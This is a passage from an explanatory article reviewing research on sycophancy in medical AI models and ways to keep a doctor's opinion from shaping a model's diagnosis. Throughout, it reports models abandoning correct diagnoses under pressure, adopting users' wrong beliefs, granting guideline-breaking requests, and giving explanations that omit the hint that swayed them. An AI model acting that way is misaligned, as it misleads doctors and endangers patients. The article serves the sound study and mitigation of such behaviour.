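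GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gave way to nearly every argument, so they ended up right about as often as the clinician. Qwen3-80B with extended reasoning rarely changed its answer and did about as badly. GPT-5 without reasoning ends up correct more often than Qwen3-80B or GPT-5 at high reasoning whenever the clinician is right in more than about 40% of disagreements. A test of sycophancy alone would still rank it far below both, because such a test measures only resilience.

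A model's rejection of an argument is also less informative if the model rejects most arguments. GPT-5 at high reasoning rejected 74% of correct arguments and 94% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a doctor who was 50% sure that an argument was correct should still be 44% sure after the model rejects it. GPT-5 without reasoning rejected only 14% of correct arguments and 54% of wrong ones, so its rejection should lower the doctor's confidence from 50% to about 20%.

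Whether a doctor gives reasons also matters, but the direction of the effect depends on the model. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and in 17% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of cases with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may examine reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though they did not test this explanation.

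More reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model either. It made GPT-5 more resilient, but *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often produced justifications for a user's incorrect suggestion when the user presented it authoritatively. Reading such a justification may make a doctor more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

### Repeated objections and one suggestion after another

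In some experiments, researchers object to a model's diagnosis repeatedly without offering arguments against it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, had ten models diagnose 897 published cases and then challenged every diagnosis four times. The challenges escalated from mild confusion ("I am a bit confused...") to a restated misconception, a personal anecdote and finally open scepticism. After all four, Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave its original diagnosis in 94% of cases, GPT-5 in 83%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 5%. The two Claude models abandoned more than half of their diagnoses at the first, mildest challenge.

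Kim and colleagues count every abandoned answer as sycophancy, even when the abandoned answer was wrong. A model that never changed its answer would therefore get a perfect score, although the results for Qwen3-80B show how unhelpful that can be.

In a second task, made up of 1,000 yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, the researchers analyzed right and wrong answers separately. GPT-5 gave up 88% of its correct answers but only 68% of its incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that models defend wrong answers more confidently. But models may instead have tended to choose "maybe" and keep it, which would produce the same pattern if many of those answers were wrong.

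A doctor may also suggest several diagnoses in turn, such as reflux, then a strained muscle, then anxiety. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by splitting multiple-choice questions into a series of smaller choices. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer. Each later turn brings another wrong answer, and the model must keep its answer or switch to the new one. Small risks add up over these turns, so a model with a 10% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion will have accepted one by the third suggestion in 27% of conversations.

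Guo and colleagues tested 15 open models along with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Most did worse when shown the options one at a time than all at once. GPT-5.2 held on to correct answers well, losing only 2.3 percentage points on a set of published cases, but it lost 29.5 points when every suggestion was wrong and it should have kept answering "none of the above". After correctly rejecting the first suggestion, models accepted a correct second suggestion about as often as an incorrect one, at rates of up to 50%. That gives their acceptance a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a doctor can't use it as evidence that the second suggestion is correct.

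*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a different sort of pressure, from a simulated emergency patient who spent ten exchanges demanding something that guidelines advise against: opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a migraine-like headache. The models played the doctor and had the relevant guideline in their instructions. Of the 19 models, Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 Mini never did. The patient's tactics hardly mattered, as fear, anecdotes and supposed studies all succeeded in 35–39% of encounters. The request mattered more; GPT-5, for example, refused all demands for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of the scans.

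All of these patients applied pressure, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would have ordered the scan for a patient who asked once and accepted the answer. It also tests treatment and investigation rather than diagnosis. It is still useful to compare with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which gives the opposite impression of the same models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never yielded to the emergency patients but abandoned 84% of its diagnoses when a user objected. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 92% of its diagnoses but granted 47% of the patients' requests. Some models may hold to a written guideline more firmly than to their own reading of a case. A hospital can't take a good score on one of these tests as evidence that a model will resist other kinds of pressure.

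### Wrong beliefs, from plausible to invented

A sensible model should resist a far-fetched suggestion more than a plausible one. Manoranjan and colleagues tested this with 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a diagnosis. The wrong diagnoses were of four increasingly far-fetched kinds: a close alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, and a disease that doesn't exist, such as "Avernex syndrome". If the man with chest pain is having a heart attack, reflux would be a close alternative and gout an unrelated disease.

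The nine models adopted the close alternative in 32.1% of conversations on average, and eight of them did better as the belief became less plausible. Some still adopted the invented disease surprisingly often, including Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which did so in half of all conversations. The two commercial models were much more resistant. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the close alternative in 15.7% of conversations and the invented disease in 2.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 10.7% and 0%.

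Despite these low rates, the patient's insistence still harmed the models' diagnoses. When the patient argued for the close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.5%, mostly to something the patient had never mentioned. Both models' accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on cases from medical exams.

In the experiment's second baseline, the patient asked a neutral question and disputed nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna still dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had given its highest confidence rating. Some of its changes under pressure are therefore instability, which a reader who compared them only with the first answer would mistake for deference.

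Training on medical material seemed to help. MedGemma 27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a close alternative, while Gemma 3 27B, which shares its base model, did so in 79.2%. But this is only one pair of models, and tests with images had already shown that a medical model can still be swayed.

### Scans, X-rays and forged documents

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 models a medical image, a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis and a wrong opinion from a patient, a medical student or a physician. GPT-4.1 chose the user's wrong answer 59% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Three of the four specialised medical models did so at least 77% of the time, two of them almost always.

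These rates overstate the user's influence because they count every answer that matches the user's, including matches that would have occurred anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a wrong answer for 43% of the images when the prompt contained no opinion, and on a two-option question, any wrong answer matches the user's. The researchers also kept only prompts that had misled models in preliminary trials. All 24 models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the need to subtract baseline matches.

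A wrong opinion can also come in a document. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models yes-or-no questions about scans and X-rays. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns, in some conversations attaching a crude fake prescription. The models gave up 80% of their correct answers. The prescription raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave in to one style of pushback from 46% to 90%. It made the newer Qwen3-VL-8B less likely to give in, perhaps because a suspicious document prompted it to recheck the scan.

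In 915 conversations, a model rejected the prescription as evidence and gave the correct answer, but in 40% of these it later switched to the wrong answer. So even when the text criticises a suggestion, a doctor can't assume that the suggestion won't affect the model's answer. Larger models may behave differently, and with yes-or-no questions, a model that changes a correct answer can only change it to the wrong one.

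### Does it matter that the user is a doctor?

Most of these experiments attribute the opinion to a patient or an unspecified user. Lopez and colleagues studied clinicians' opinions throughout, but they did not test the same opinions attributed to patients, so their results can't show whether a doctor's status adds to the effect.

The clearest evidence that status matters comes from dentistry. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) wrote three versions of each of 200 cases, half of which included images. The first version gave no opinion, the second added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist. They tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in Turkish, with the extra reasoning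 features switched off.

Accuracy averaged 58.8% without an opinion and 35.5% with the specialist's. The odds that a model would adopt the wrong diagnosis were almost three times as high when it came from the specialist as when it had no named source. The models' average stated confidence also fell, from 90% to 77%, but it was no longer higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The researchers asked each question only once, so any single change of answer could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a 23-point drop in accuracy across 1,000 answers per version.

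Yuan and colleagues conclude that models yield more to apparent authority, but their figures vary by model. Averaged over the three types of prompt for each kind of user, GPT-4.1 followed physicians 55% of the time and patients 59%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed physicians 47% of the time and patients 44%. Some of the patients' prompts also appealed to authority by citing a diagnosis from a hospital in a richer region.

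*Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* (2026) reports a much lower overall rate. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, gave sycophantic answers 7.1% of the time when nine kinds of user challenged their treatment advice. Geduk and colleagues report that vulnerable users, such as a medical student, were the most effective challengers, ahead of the authority figures. The rate may be low partly because every case had a unanimous correct treatment, making the models less likely to change their answers.

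The experiments do not give a single figure for how much more a doctor's word influences a model than a patient's. The dental experiment found a large effect, and it is the closest to a model reading a colleague's opinion in a referral letter. To settle the question for a doctor's own suspicion typed into the prompt, researchers would need to test the same sentence attributed to a doctor, to a patient and to no one, repeating each version many times.

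### What written cases leave out

The newest models in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which Manoranjan and colleagues tested with thinking modes off and only against patients' beliefs. The experiments on clinicians' opinions used slightly older models. Companies have since released stronger models, and the exact percentages probably won't carry over to them. Models of the same age differ so much that a hospital would need to test the model it uses, with the settings it uses.

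A written case also contains all the information available in the experiment. A real doctor's hunch may rest on something left out of the prompt, but in a written case any weight the model gives to a wrong opinion counts as an error.

The choice of cases can exaggerate or reduce the effect of a doctor's opinion. The journal cases are unusually hard, so an opinion can sway the answer more than it would with a typical patient. But the published solutions may have been in some models' training data, which would help those models resist a wrong opinion. This is unlikely to have changed the results much, because Lopez and colleagues found no consistent advantage on cases published before the models' training data ended. In the graded-belief experiment, the patients described their symptoms in clinical terms that few real patients would use, and the simulated clinicians argued more neatly than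 a doctor typing between appointments would.

Researchers also decide in advance how often the clinician is wrong. A hospital can learn from their results how often a model follows a wrong opinion, but the number of patients affected also depends on how often its doctors hold one and type it in. Lopez and colleagues also did not measure what doctors do with a steered answer. A doctor who recognises their own list in the model's reply might discount it, or might feel reassured and send the patient home.

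## Experiments on keeping the doctor's opinion from shaping the answer

The simplest way to keep a model from repeating the doctor's opinion is to get its diagnosis before sharing that opinion. In a blind query, the doctor opens a new conversation, enters the findings without any suspected diagnosis, and asks for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The doctor saves the answer before adding "I think this is reflux" if a discussion seems useful.

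### Why the opinion has to stay out of the conversation

The baseline prompts in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues were in effect blind queries, because they contained only the case, so the results show how much a blind query can help. In the worst example, a case that practising clinicians had worked on, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 90% of its answers from the description alone, but in only 2% when the prompt also contained a list of diagnoses from a clinician who had missed the correct one. In three of the four other cases with such lists, GPT-4o still included the correct diagnosis every time.

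Telling the model to do its own analysis first is not enough. The standing instructions in these experiments told it to do that and to label who had proposed each item, but the clinician's list was already in the prompt.

Telling a model to ignore something it has read can make the bias worse. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. On a log-odds scale, where each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, these details moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.9 points on average. When the researchers told it to answer as if it didn't know the details, its answers were 9.2 points away from those it gave without seeing them. When they added a version of the case without the details and told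 the model to consider only that version, the gap was still 7.3 points. Starting a new conversation without the information avoids the problem, provided the tool carries over no memory of earlier conversations.

The doctor should also read the blind answer directly, because a model that knows the doctor's opinion may pass it on selectively. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and another person, Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 the verdict of a copy of itself that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Neither experiment was medical and both models are old, but no model can be swayed by an opinion it never receives. Getting a blind answer requires an extra query and waiting for the result.

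After the doctor adds an opinion, the model's next answer is no longer independent of it. Manoranjan and colleagues had models diagnose each case before the patient voiced a mistaken belief. The models then changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations, mostly after the patient's first remark.

### What a blind query lets through

A blind query leaves out the doctor's conclusion, but it still reflects the doctor's choice of findings, and any notes the doctor pastes in may contain a suspected diagnosis such as "?reflux". The doctor can delete a stated diagnosis, but a missing finding, such as the sweating, is harder to notice.

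One possible remedy is to have a model rewrite the question in neutral terms. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Green Shielding* with 2,697 questions that patients had sent to a medical website. A model turned each question into a short third-person case description, leaving out the patient's own guess, irrelevant details and expressions of worry. Five models then answered both versions. The researchers compared the answers with reference lists of plausible diagnoses, the most likely diagnoses, and dangerous diagnoses that a doctor should rule out.

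After the rewriting, the models listed fewer diagnoses and a larger share of them were plausible, but they missed more of the likely and dangerous ones. For the man with chest pain, a model might list eight diagnoses before the rewriting, six of them plausible, and four afterward, all plausible. The plausible share rises from 75% to 100%, but the shorter list is much worse if it leaves out a heart attack. The models also expressed uncertainty less often and made many more claims about the patient that the text didn't support. Neutral rewriting may therefore reduce one fault while increasing hallucination.

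Removing only the guesses and irrelevant details changed little, perhaps because patients' guesses are often reasonable, so this doesn't show that guesses are harmless. In a pilot experiment, Li and colleagues added a belief that contradicted GPT-4.1-mini's usual answer, and its accuracy on one set of exam questions fell from 59.9% to 49.2%. Three language models produced the reference lists, and when two clinicians checked the lists for 50 questions, both found dangerous diagnoses missing for 10 of them.

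### Having a second model make the diagnosis

Another design separates taking the history from making the diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested it with simulated patients based on 1,273 exam questions. A neutral patient described the case evenly, while a biased patient believed a wrong answer and stressed the findings that fitted it, without leaving out the others. After three rounds of conversation, either the model that had taken the history or a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, read the transcript and chose one of four answers. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the six models that took histories.

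| Model taking the history | Same model diagnoses, neutral patient | Same model diagnoses, biased patient | o1-mini diagnoses, neutral patient | o1-mini diagnoses, biased patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |

With biased patients, the second model improved accuracy for five of the six models, by about 10 to 39 percentage points. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to the division of labour, but much of it probably came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since accuracy also rose with neutral patients.

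The patient's bias also reached o1-mini through the transcript. When GPT-4o took the history, a biased patient lowered accuracy by 8.5 points if GPT-4o made the diagnosis and by 12.4 points if o1-mini did. When o1-mini did both, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. A fresh model is therefore not blinded if it reads a conversation shaped by someone's expectation. These transcripts included the patient's stated belief, so a second model that received only the findings might have done better. All the models are old and the bias was the patient's, but a doctor who pastes in a colleague's notes creates a similar situation.

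### Warning the model that the doctor may be wrong

Sometimes the clinician's opinion is already in the prompt, for example in a referral letter. Lopez and colleagues tested three warnings for this situation. The first changed the standing instructions to describe the user as an inexperienced clinician who is highly prone to mistakes. In the second, a statement placed before the clinician's opinion began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked the model not to let that reasoning affect its conclusions. The third combined the two.

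They tried the warnings on GPT-5 without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without a warning, the flawed opinion reduced the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1% for GPT-5, from 70.5% to 67.3% for Claude and from 76.6% to 73.7% for Gemini. Each warning reversed the drop for GPT-5 and Gemini. The first warning did the same for Claude, and the other two raised its figure to about 73%, above the 70.5% it reached with no opinion. The warnings also preserved the large gains from an expert's opinion.

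In the published prompts, the example of a flawed opinion with the statement of doubt includes the correct diagnosis, which flawed opinions were supposed to omit. This is probably a documentation error, since models that had seen the correct diagnosis would have listed it far more often.

The warning had less effect on the top-ranked diagnosis, so a doctor who reads only that one would hardly benefit. After the flawed opinion, Claude put the correct diagnosis first in 35.9% of answers without a warning and in 40–43% with one. GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all.

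The warnings also reduced how often the models repeated the clinician's harmful next steps, as these averages for the three models show.

| Worst likely harm | In at least one of 20 answers, no warning | In at least one of 20 answers, with warning | In more than half of the answers, no warning | In more than half of the answers, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
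| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The most dangerous steps were the hardest to remove. GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once without a warning, and between 10 and 14 with a warning. GPT-5 may also suggest some of these steps from the case alone, and a warning about the clinician wouldn't remove those.

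A warning takes almost no effort to add, and a hospital can put one in the standing instructions so doctors don't have to remember it. But a model that gives the doctor's opinion less weight may also be harder to correct. Lopez and colleagues report results only for opinions supplied with the case, so we don't know from their work whether a model given the warning would still change its answer in response to a good argument later.

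Other experiments had less success with simple instructions. When Zuo and colleagues told models to watch for the patient's bias, the change in accuracy ranged from −2.5 to +7.8 percentage points. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. In the disputes that Christian and Mazor used, telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other person over the user. The models in these experiments had to choose a single answer, whereas a list has room for both the doctor's diagnosis and the correct one. This may explain why the warnings restored the correct diagnosis to the list more reliably than to first place.

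### Considering the opposite suggestion

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. They measured sycophancy by nudging a model towards "yes" in one prompt and towards "no" in another:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudged towards yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudged towards no})}$$

A small constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes, this is reflux" 80% of the time when the doctor suggests reflux and 8% of the time when the doctor suggests it isn't, the score is 1. A score of 0 means the doctor's suggestion made no difference.

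The remedy is a prompt with ten worked examples and five steps. The model notes what the user suggests, considers how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, gives the answer it would reach if it ignored the user, and then decides on its final answer. On debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter, the prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score for users who sounded certain from 1.40 to 0.02. Without the prompt, the model was about 25 times as likely to say yes when nudged towards yes; with it, the model was about equally likely to say yes either way. Just telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama 4 Scout agree more.

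The five steps worked better for some models than others. Gemma 3 4B still leaned towards users who sounded certain, while Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned against them, as it had before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence when it followed the steps, but the researchers didn't check this in other models. The comparison also somewhat favours the five steps, because they gave models room to reason, while the simple instruction required a one-word answer. The five steps take more computation because the prompt and answer are longer. The method also still needs a test on diagnoses, because debate questions have no correct answer.

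### Longer reasoning

A hospital can also set some models to reason longer. This protected GPT-5 from the flawed opinion and led it to copy fewer harmful steps, but it did not consistently protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also helped Qwen3-80B, which lost 11.7 percentage points in diagnostic inclusion without extended reasoning and 3.9 points with it. However, a small reasoning budget sometimes left the Claude models more vulnerable than having no reasoning budget.

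The drawback was that GPT-5 rejected most of a clinician's correct arguments at every reasoning setting. This does no harm in a blind query, which contains no argument to accept, but it makes a later discussion less useful. For models that readily follow the clinician, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting an independent answer before any discussion. They recommend using models that resist the clinician's arguments as a separate second opinion rather than for discussion. Longer reasoning also takes more time and costs more money.

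### Does a blind query waste the doctor's expertise?

One objection to a blind query is that it withholds useful information, since an expert's opinion improved every model's list.

That gain matters less when the doctor's and model's diagnoses are combined. Suppose the doctor's list contains the correct diagnosis for 100 patients. GPT-5 without extended reasoning would list it for about 76 of them in a blind query and about 96 after seeing the doctor's list. The 20 extra mentions add no new diagnosis, because the doctor had already thought of it in every case. For another 100 patients whose correct diagnosis is missing from the doctor's list, GPT-5 would supply it for about 76 in a blind query but only 65 after seeing the list. In practice, the diagnoses that doctors miss may be harder for models too, which would lower both the 76 and the 65.

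The doctor's opinion could still help order the list, which can affect which test the doctor requests first. The doctor can share it after saving the blind answer. If the hunch rests on something not yet in the prompt, such as the man looking grey, the doctor can enter that as a finding without naming a diagnosis.

### The blind query for the man with chest pain

The man's doctor opens a new conversation and types: "Man, 58. Burning pain in the middle of the chest since last night, after a heavy meal. Sweating. No ECG or blood tests yet. Rank the possible diagnoses, include dangerous ones, and suggest the next test." The prompt leaves out the doctor's suspicion, the front desk's "?reflux" and the plan to try antacids. Saying that he hasn't had an ECG may also make the model less likely to assume a normal one.

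Suppose a doctor describes a patient to the model without giving an opinion, and the model ranks a heart attack first. The doctor saves the answer, then adds "I think this is reflux", and the model moves reflux to the top. The doctor has given it no new finding, so the switch is no reason to skip the ECG. If the model had ranked reflux first before seeing the doctor's opinion, its agreement would have been better evidence, unless the doctor had forgotten to mention that the patient was sweating.

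## Tests of checks that use the model's own answers

A doctor can check a model's answer without consulting another source by asking the same question again to see whether the answer changes, asking the model how confident it is, or reading the reasoning it wrote before answering. Researchers have tested all three on medical questions. Asking again works best on errors that vary from one answer to the next, so it may miss an echo of the doctor's opinion, which often doesn't vary.

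### Asking the same question several times

If a model has little basis for an answer, it will often give a different one next time. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. A program asks the same question several times, with the model set to allow some randomness. It then puts answers with the same meaning into one group, however they are worded. From the groups it calculates

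$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. *H* is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. The program flags the question if *H* is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model names the most likely cause of the man's chest pain ten times. Seven answers mean a heart attack, two mean reflux and one means a strained muscle. With logarithms to base 10, the three groups contribute 0.11, 0.14 and 0.10, so *H* is about 0.35, and a threshold of 0.3 would flag the question. If nine answers had meant a heart attack and one reflux, *H* would be about 0.14 and the question would pass.

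Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal described the method in *Nature* in 2024. It is designed to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the model could just as easily have given a different answer.

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, including Kossen and Gal, tested semantic entropy on medical questions in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025). They had GPT-4o answer more than 1,600 British specialist exam questions in obstetrics and gynaecology, ten times each, and compared semantic entropy with perplexity, which measures how unsure the model was of its wording. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen correct one 76% of the time (an AUROC of 0.76). Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.62, and random guessing would give 0.5.

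Three specialists then judged the answers to 105 of the questions, and semantic entropy scored 0.97 against their judgements. That score is probably too high, because the specialists also assessed the grouping and so may have seen how divided the answers were. When the answers fell into two groups, they judged the more common answer correct for only 11% of questions, compared with 32% in the automatic scoring. Even when all ten answers fell into one group, they judged the answer correct for only 90% of questions (apparently 19 of 21).

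The program grouped all the answers correctly for only 30% of the 105 questions. It puts two answers together only if each implies the other, a strict rule for medical language. "Heart attack" implies "acute coronary syndrome", a broader term for a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but the reverse doesn't hold. Separating the two would overstate the model's uncertainty. The program could also hide an error if it merged answers that differ, because the model would then seem more certain than it is.

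Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, used the method as a filter. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered 706 questions about medical images 15 times each, and the researchers discarded every question with an entropy above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions remained. For GPT-4.1, 499 questions remained and accuracy rose from 54.8% to about 68%. (The published summary gives 63.8%, which doesn't fit the reported gain of 13.5 points.)

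Based on these figures, the filter removed about 262 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers and 110 of its 365 correct ones. At the same rates, in a clinic where 5% of answers were wrong, only about one in eight of the answers it removed would be wrong.

Much of the gain also came from dropping the hard questions. The filter kept 114 of GPT-4o's 125 questions about the type of scan but only 11 of 125 about the abnormality shown, and GPT-4o got 4 of those 11 right. For GPT-4.1, the filter kept 31 of the abnormality questions, and the model did slightly worse on them than on the full set. A doctor asking these models for a diagnosis would usually have got no answer, and the answers that passed were mostly wrong. Both models are old, and newer ones may do much better with images. Wienholt and colleagues report that the check took about six seconds and cost about $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing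 the answers with one another.

### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Asking a model the same question again can't expose an error that it makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on general questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Models tend to repeat these misconceptions confidently, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

Answers that echo the doctor's opinion can be just as consistent. The clinical tests of semantic entropy did not put a doctor's opinion in the prompt, but a hypothetical example shows the problem. Suppose the man is having a heart attack, and that in ten blind queries the model answers "heart attack" six times, "reflux" three times and "strained muscle" once. *H* is 0.39, so the program flags the question. The doctor then adds "I think this is reflux", which gives no new information about the patient, and the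 model answers "reflux" nine times and "heart attack" once. Because the answers are now more consistent, *H* falls to 0.14 and the program passes the wrong diagnosis.

Something similar happened in the case where a clinician's list made GPT-4o drop the correct diagnosis from nearly all of its answers. Asking again with the list still in the prompt would almost never have recovered that diagnosis.

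It therefore makes more sense to measure entropy on the blind query. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) does this in research, measuring how divided a model's answers are before a user applies any pressure. This helps distinguish a model that abandons a consistent answer from one whose answers were already divided. For a doctor, divided blind answers are also a warning that the model may be easy to sway.

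Asking the model the same question repeatedly has been more useful against harmful next steps. Lopez and colleagues tried a majority filter, which keeps a step only if it appears in more than half of 20 answers. When the prompt contained the clinician's flawed opinion, the filter cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. For 10 of the 21 variants, it would have removed all of these steps. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B repeated the clinician's steps so consistently that 29.6% and 33.3% of the potentially fatal ones remained after filtering. When the prompt contained an expert's opinion instead, the filter kept 73.1% of the helpful steps and removed 20.5%.

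That drop overstates the gain for a doctor who reads only one answer, because a single answer would usually leave out the rarer steps anyway. The filter removes errors the model makes occasionally, but it also guarantees that frequent ones appear. If a harmful step is in 12 of 20 answers, a single answer has a 60% chance of including it, while the filtered answer always includes it.

Lopez and colleagues tested the filter only on next steps. I would be wary of extending it to diagnoses, because a list of possible conditions should include unlikely but deadly ones. A tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, might appear in only 4 of 20 lists for the man with chest pain, but his doctor would still want to see it there.

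### Asking the model how confident it is

Asking the model for a confidence figure takes one extra question instead of ten or twenty. The figure should be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It should also be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right in 80% of cases and always gives 80% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't use that figure to decide which answers to check.

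Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared several measures of uncertainty in ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. They measured stated confidence by showing the model its own answer and asking how certain it was. Semantic entropy did best overall, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86 for the two reasoning models. The questions had fixed options, so the program could group answers by the option chosen, which avoids most of the grouping errors in the obstetrics study. Stated confidence was less reliable, though it tended to be better in larger models.

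Wrong answers from more accurate models were not always easier to detect. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones best for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, which answered only 51% of the obstetrics questions correctly. Results also varied by specialty and question type, so a hospital can't assume that a good overall score will hold for a particular complaint, such as chest pain.

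The doctor's opinion can distort the confidence figure as well as the diagnosis, as the dental experiment by Geduk and colleagues showed. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that most uncertainty measures are calculated from the answer, so a bias in the answer may carry over into them. It introduces a method, SyRoUP, that accounts for the user's suggestion and gives more accurate estimates. A better estimate may give the doctor reason to distrust "reflux", but it doesn't show what diagnosis the model would have given without the remark.

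### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the doctor's remark influenced the diagnosis, the remark might appear in that reasoning.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint such as "The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases and the other two models' almost never did, so most of the explanations gave readers no sign that there had been a hint. The hint reads more like an answer key than a colleague's guess, so a doctor's opinion may well have less effect.

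Afolabi and colleagues also removed single steps of the reasoning, and only about 10% of removals changed the answer. They conclude that the written steps often don't determine the answer. That may be right, but removing a step from sound reasoning can also leave the answer unchanged. For example, if three findings point to a heart attack, removing one shouldn't change the diagnosis.

A model's reasoning and its final response can differ in how much they reveal. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions. The sentence either gave an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or simply asserted that the wrong option was correct. The last two columns of the table come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

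| Model | Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | Response left out the invented evidence | Response left out the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion, which is closer to "I think this is reflux", misled the models more, and their responses mentioned it less often. In 61–88% of the responses that didn't mention the assertion, the model had chosen the asserted option. So when a response doesn't mention a doctor's remark, the doctor can't conclude that the remark had no effect. The models' reasoning mentioned the misleading sentence much more often, in 81–98% of cases, but the companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning.

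The source of the assertion mattered greatly. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than usual when the assertion came from an authority, 53 points when it had no named source, and only 4 points when it came from a patient. Each question had only one kind of source, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough that experiments with patients' opinions may greatly understate the influence of a doctor's opinion.

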